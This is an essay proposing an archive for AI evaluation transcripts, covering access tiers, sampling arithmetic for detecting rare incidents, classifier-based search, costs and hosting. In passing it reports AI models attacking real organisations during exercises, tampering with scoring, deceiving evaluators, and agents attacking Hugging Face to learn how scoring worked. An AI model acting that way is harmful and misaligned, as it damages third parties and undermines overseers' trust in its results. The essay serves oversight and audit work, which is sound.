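The archive would set the conditions for each exercise, so it would make 470 decisions instead of 141,000. But a model can do something unexpected in a harmless exercise, such as reaching a real company's computer. All the transcripts should therefore start in the enclave while software scans them for real names, addresses and signs of internet access. In Anthropic's large search, the first scan flagged just under 2% of transcripts. At that rate, about 2,300 of the 120,000 would stay in the enclave until someone had checked them.

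Registered users would not see the models' reasoning, because a competitor could use it as training data. A user with this access could not have found Anthropic's evidence of biased reasoning, which came largely from what its models wrote while they worked.

The deposit leaves out three of the seven tiers. At tiers 2 and 3 the archive would lose control of the files, and the observer at tier 5 could not stop a reader from remembering a short set of instructions.

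For the 600 most dangerous transcripts, researchers would submit a program to the archive and receive only numerical results. The Cross-National Data Center in Luxembourg already runs such a service, LISSY, for survey data. An archive of transcripts would have to forbid text in the output and limit repeated queries, because someone could otherwise recover a passage by asking many yes-or-no questions about it.

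### A journalist, an academic, a rival and a regulator

Suppose the developer announces that its newest model succeeded in 61% of attempts. A journalist could download the open scores and count 28,670 successes in 47,000 attempts, which is 61%. The catalogue record shows that 100 of this model's attempts are missing. If all of them had failed, the score would have been 28,670/47,100, or 60.9%, so the server failure can't have inflated the score much. The journalist could also register and read some of the 120,000 transcripts to see what the developer counts as a success. The journalist would probably need to work with an approved researcher to use anything in the enclave.

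An academic with an approved project could test the judgements behind the score. In the enclave, they could re-score the transcripts with a different grader, read the reasoning, and search for behaviour that the developer hadn't looked for. Any quotation would go through output review before publication. The archive would have to drop the usual ban on investigating a particular organisation, since the project might be about the developer.

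A rival developer would have the skill and motive to find mistakes, but also a motive to copy. It could run the 400 published exercises on its own models and compare the results with the open scores. It should not have access to the enclave, though it could submit a grader and receive totals for all 141,000 transcripts. Since people can register with false details, the depositor should assume competitors will read whatever registered users can read.

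Only a regulator could check the deposit against the developer's systems. With the right legal powers, its inspectors could compare the list of runs with computing bills and network logs, and read the 600 transcripts in a secure room. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. An archive could supply the transcripts, but a regulator or an invited investigator would have to get the rest from the developer.

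### What a random sample can find

The academic might start by reading 3,000 transcripts chosen at random. Suppose none shows a serious incident, meaning an attack on a real system.

If a share p of all transcripts were serious, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.1%. If the academic found none, they could therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of the transcripts are serious. But 0.1% of 141,000 is about 140, so the full set could still contain that many attacks on real systems.

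Anthropic's July review found six such runs in a set of this size. If the invented deposit also contained six, each would have a 3,000/141,000 chance of being in the sample, and the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − 3,000/141,000)⁶ ≈ 12%.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six, the academic would need a sample of about 55,000 transcripts, or 39% of the deposit. Reading them at half an hour each would take one person nearly 14 years of full-time work. Half an hour may be too low, because Anthropic reports that the runs in its four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. A 95% chance of finding all six would require about 139,800 transcripts, nearly the whole deposit.

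The same 3,000 transcripts would be excellent evidence about common behaviour. If the models had tampered with the scoring in 3% of runs, the sample would contain about 90 examples, and the academic could put the true rate between roughly 2.4% and 3.6%. Finding rare incidents, however, requires a machine search of every transcript.

A machine search can miss serious transcripts and will flag many that aren't serious. Suppose it has a 90% chance of recognising each serious transcript, independently of the others. It will almost certainly find at least one of the six, but it has only a 53% chance of finding them all (0.9⁶). If it flags 2% of the deposit, the academic has about 2,800 transcripts to examine, of which at most six are serious.

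Reading another 3,000 transcripts from the remainder would not show whether the search had missed any incidents, because the same arithmetic applies. A better test is to plant known examples in the deposit before the search. If the search finds all 60 of 60 planted examples, its miss rate for examples of that kind is probably below 5%, though real incidents may be harder to recognise.

The search should also use more than one method. Anthropic tested its newer safeguards on its three main incidents and found that the classifiers for automatic use of its products would have blocked two, while its cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three. A search that combined reasoning, commands and network logs would be less likely to miss something than a search that relied on only one of them.

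Finding one serious transcript makes the next ones easier to find. In four of the six runs in Anthropic's July review, a model attacked the same organisation during the same exercise. An academic who found any one of them could look up the exercise's code in the open scores and read the other runs.

### What would the archive cost?

Storage would cost very little. If the average transcript had two million tokens of about four characters each, the whole deposit would take up about 1.1 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

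Staff would cost more. The UK Data Service's £37.5 million grant covers six years, or about £6.3 million a year. The service has 54,427 registered users, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25*, so an archive for AI evaluations could start much smaller. GESIS is a poor guide to the cost because it also runs surveys and does research. Its annual budget grew from €28.4 million in 2015–2017 to €40.0 million in 2022–2024, according to the Leibniz-Gemeinschaft, and in the later period its basic archiving service took in an average of 101 new datasets a year.

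The University of Manchester's *£7m investment in UK Data Service for social science skills training* (2023) gives a more useful figure. The university receives £7 million of the grant to support a team of 13, or about £90,000 per person per year. At that rate, 15 people would cost about £1.35 million a year. Whether 15 would be enough depends mainly on how much output they have to review. The UK Data Service's *Annual Report 2023-24* lists 828 SecureLab users and 458 released outputs, so a new archive with a few dozen projects might have only a few reviews a week. Quotations from transcripts would take longer to check than tables.

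The machine search could cost more than the staff. The investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model access on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, searching 141,000 transcripts would cost about $43 million, which is more than ICPSR's entire annual budget of about $30 million (ICPSR, *Council Minutes*, 2025).

That estimate is probably far too high for an ordinary deposit, because the OpenAI transcripts were unusually long and the investigators searched them for twelve kinds of behaviour. An archive could also run a cheap first scan and send only 2% of the transcripts for close reading, cutting the cost of that stage to about $850,000. But this would find only the kinds of behaviour that the first scan covers. Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that deceived its evaluators without going online.

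### Is an archive worth the money?

Estimates for existing archives are favourable. Charles Beagrie Ltd and CSES's *Economic Impact Evaluation of the Economic and Social Data Service* (2012) examined the forerunner of the UK Data Service, which had about 23,000 active users and cost around £3.3 million a year to run. Neil Beagrie and the economist John Houghton surveyed its users and depositors. Users were willing to pay around £25 million a year in total. Beagrie and Houghton subtracted what it already cost users to obtain the data and put the benefit at about £21 million. Subtracting the running costs left £18 million, or 5.4 times those costs.

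They also modelled the extra research that the service made possible. They estimated that each year's spending on the data and the service would return between 2.5 and 10 times as much over 30 years.

The range is wide because much of the calculation depends on assumptions and on what people say in surveys. Users said they would want up to £111 million a year to give up the service, more than four times what they said they would pay for it. No money changed hands in either case. The study also valued the data and the service together, although some of the data would have existed without an archive.

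Later estimates support the same conclusion. EMBL (2021) reports that Beagrie and Houghton found that the value of open biological data at a European institute was between 11 and 100 times the estimated cost. A closer comparison is ADR UK, which gives researchers secure access to linked government records. Its evaluation estimated a benefit of about £5 for every £1 spent and described slow access to data as one of the main remaining problems. All these studies come from organisations with an interest in a good result or from consultants the funders hired.

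An AI archive could not count on the same returns, because it would have fewer users. The £21 million benefit in the 2012 study comes to roughly £900 per active user. At that rate, an archive costing £2 million a year would need about 2,200 active users to break even, far more than SecureLab has.

Its value would depend much more on whether a few audits found something important that the developer had missed. The 2012 study didn't try to estimate the monetary value of such effects. It included case studies of research on climate, knife crime and obesity, but it was difficult to show conclusively that the data had changed any policy. An AI archive should expect the same difficulty and not promise its funders a ratio of benefits to costs.

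### Who should run it?

Four kinds of organisation could hold the deposit, and each has a different weakness:

| Host | Independence | Security clearance | Funding | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing archive | Good, if developers have no veto | Vets researchers, but seldom for national security | Grants and memberships, which can end | National law may exclude some foreign users |
| Government institute | Independent of developers, but not of ministers | Strongest | Public, and subject to political change | Foreign developers may not want to deposit there |
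| Industry body | Weak, because its members are the depositors | Depends on its members | Reliable while members are satisfied | Could work across borders |
| New non-profit | Good on paper | Would have to build it | Probably a few donors | Could choose its country, but not escape its laws |

An existing archive would bring experience that the others lack. The UK Data Archive has been certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, since 2010. The UK Data Service is accredited until March 2030 to prepare and provide data under the Digital Economy Act. In the United States, ICPSR (2025) describes upgrading several of its archives to the federal government's "Moderate" security level, which is for systems where a breach would do serious damage. There is a higher level for systems where the damage would be catastrophic, and the 600 most dangerous transcripts might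 well need it.

Money is a bigger worry for ICPSR. Sponsored projects supplied 73% of its revenue in the 2024 financial year, according to ICPSR, and by June 2025 three federal agencies had terminated grants. ICPSR still expected a surplus of $1.6 million and held $10 million in reserves, but its director wanted about $15 million, enough for half a year's spending. An archive that promises to keep transcripts for decades should hold at least half a year's spending in reserve.

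ICPSR was also taking legal advice on US restrictions on sharing "bulk data" with users in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. These rules might not apply to a transcript without personal data, but export controls could have a similar effect. A Chinese academic who wanted to check an American company's evaluation might need an archive in a third country, and the company might refuse to deposit there.

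A government institute could require security clearance for staff and readers, and might persuade developers that their secrets were safe. But governments also remove data. ICPSR's staff downloaded more than 1,500 federal datasets that they feared would disappear. Some institutes also run evaluations, so they would be archiving evidence of their own mistakes. Anthropic mentions an incident during the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Claude Mythos 5. An institute that held the transcripts of its own test would be in the same position as a developer that held its own.

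An industry body could obtain deposits most easily, because developers would trust it with their secrets. For the same reason, outsiders would have little cause to trust its decisions about access. It could still agree on formats and pay for converters, neither of which requires independence.

A new non-profit could write good rules from the start, but it would depend on voluntary deposits until a law required them. Because it would need next year's transcripts from the same few developers, it would be under pressure when deciding whether to give a critic access. METR had a similar worry about discouraging companies from admitting outsiders.

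The best choice is probably to put the 600 most dangerous transcripts in a government facility and everything else in an existing archive. Developers could pay part of the cost through a levy, as long as a public funder collected it so that no company could punish the archive by withdrawing its money.

### Would a central archive attract thieves?

A single archive of every developer's dangerous transcripts would be a tempting target, and a thief could carry the invented deposit away on one drive. Some attackers might be AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the scoring worked, and an archive of private exercises and graders would contain that kind of information. The archive's computers should therefore be unreachable from any network where models are being tested.

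The usual reply is to leave the files at several sites and share only the catalogue. European archives already do this through the CESSDA Data Catalogue, which lets researchers search many national collections at once. In Britain, UKRI describes nine pilot projects with £3 million of funding. They include work on federated data services, in which separate archives operate as one.

Whether splitting the files across sites reduces the danger depends on what a thief wants. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. With four sites instead of one, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴), but each breach exposes only a quarter of the files. Splitting is worthwhile for commercial secrets and private test items, because stealing a quarter of them does much less damage than stealing them all.

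Spreading hazardous content across several sites can do more harm than good. If one page is enough to help an attacker, four sites give the attacker four chances to find such a page. A flaw in software that all four use could also expose them all at once. Backups have the same drawback. GESIS keeps copies in different places to avoid losing data, but each extra copy of a dangerous transcript gives an attacker another chance to steal it.

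The archive should therefore keep copies of the ordinary files at several sites but store the 600 most dangerous transcripts in as few places as possible, perhaps one secure facility and one encrypted backup. If no facility is secure enough, the developer could keep these transcripts while the archive held their checksums. The public catalogue should give the number of restricted transcripts, the reason for the restriction and the date of the next review, but not where the transcripts are stored.
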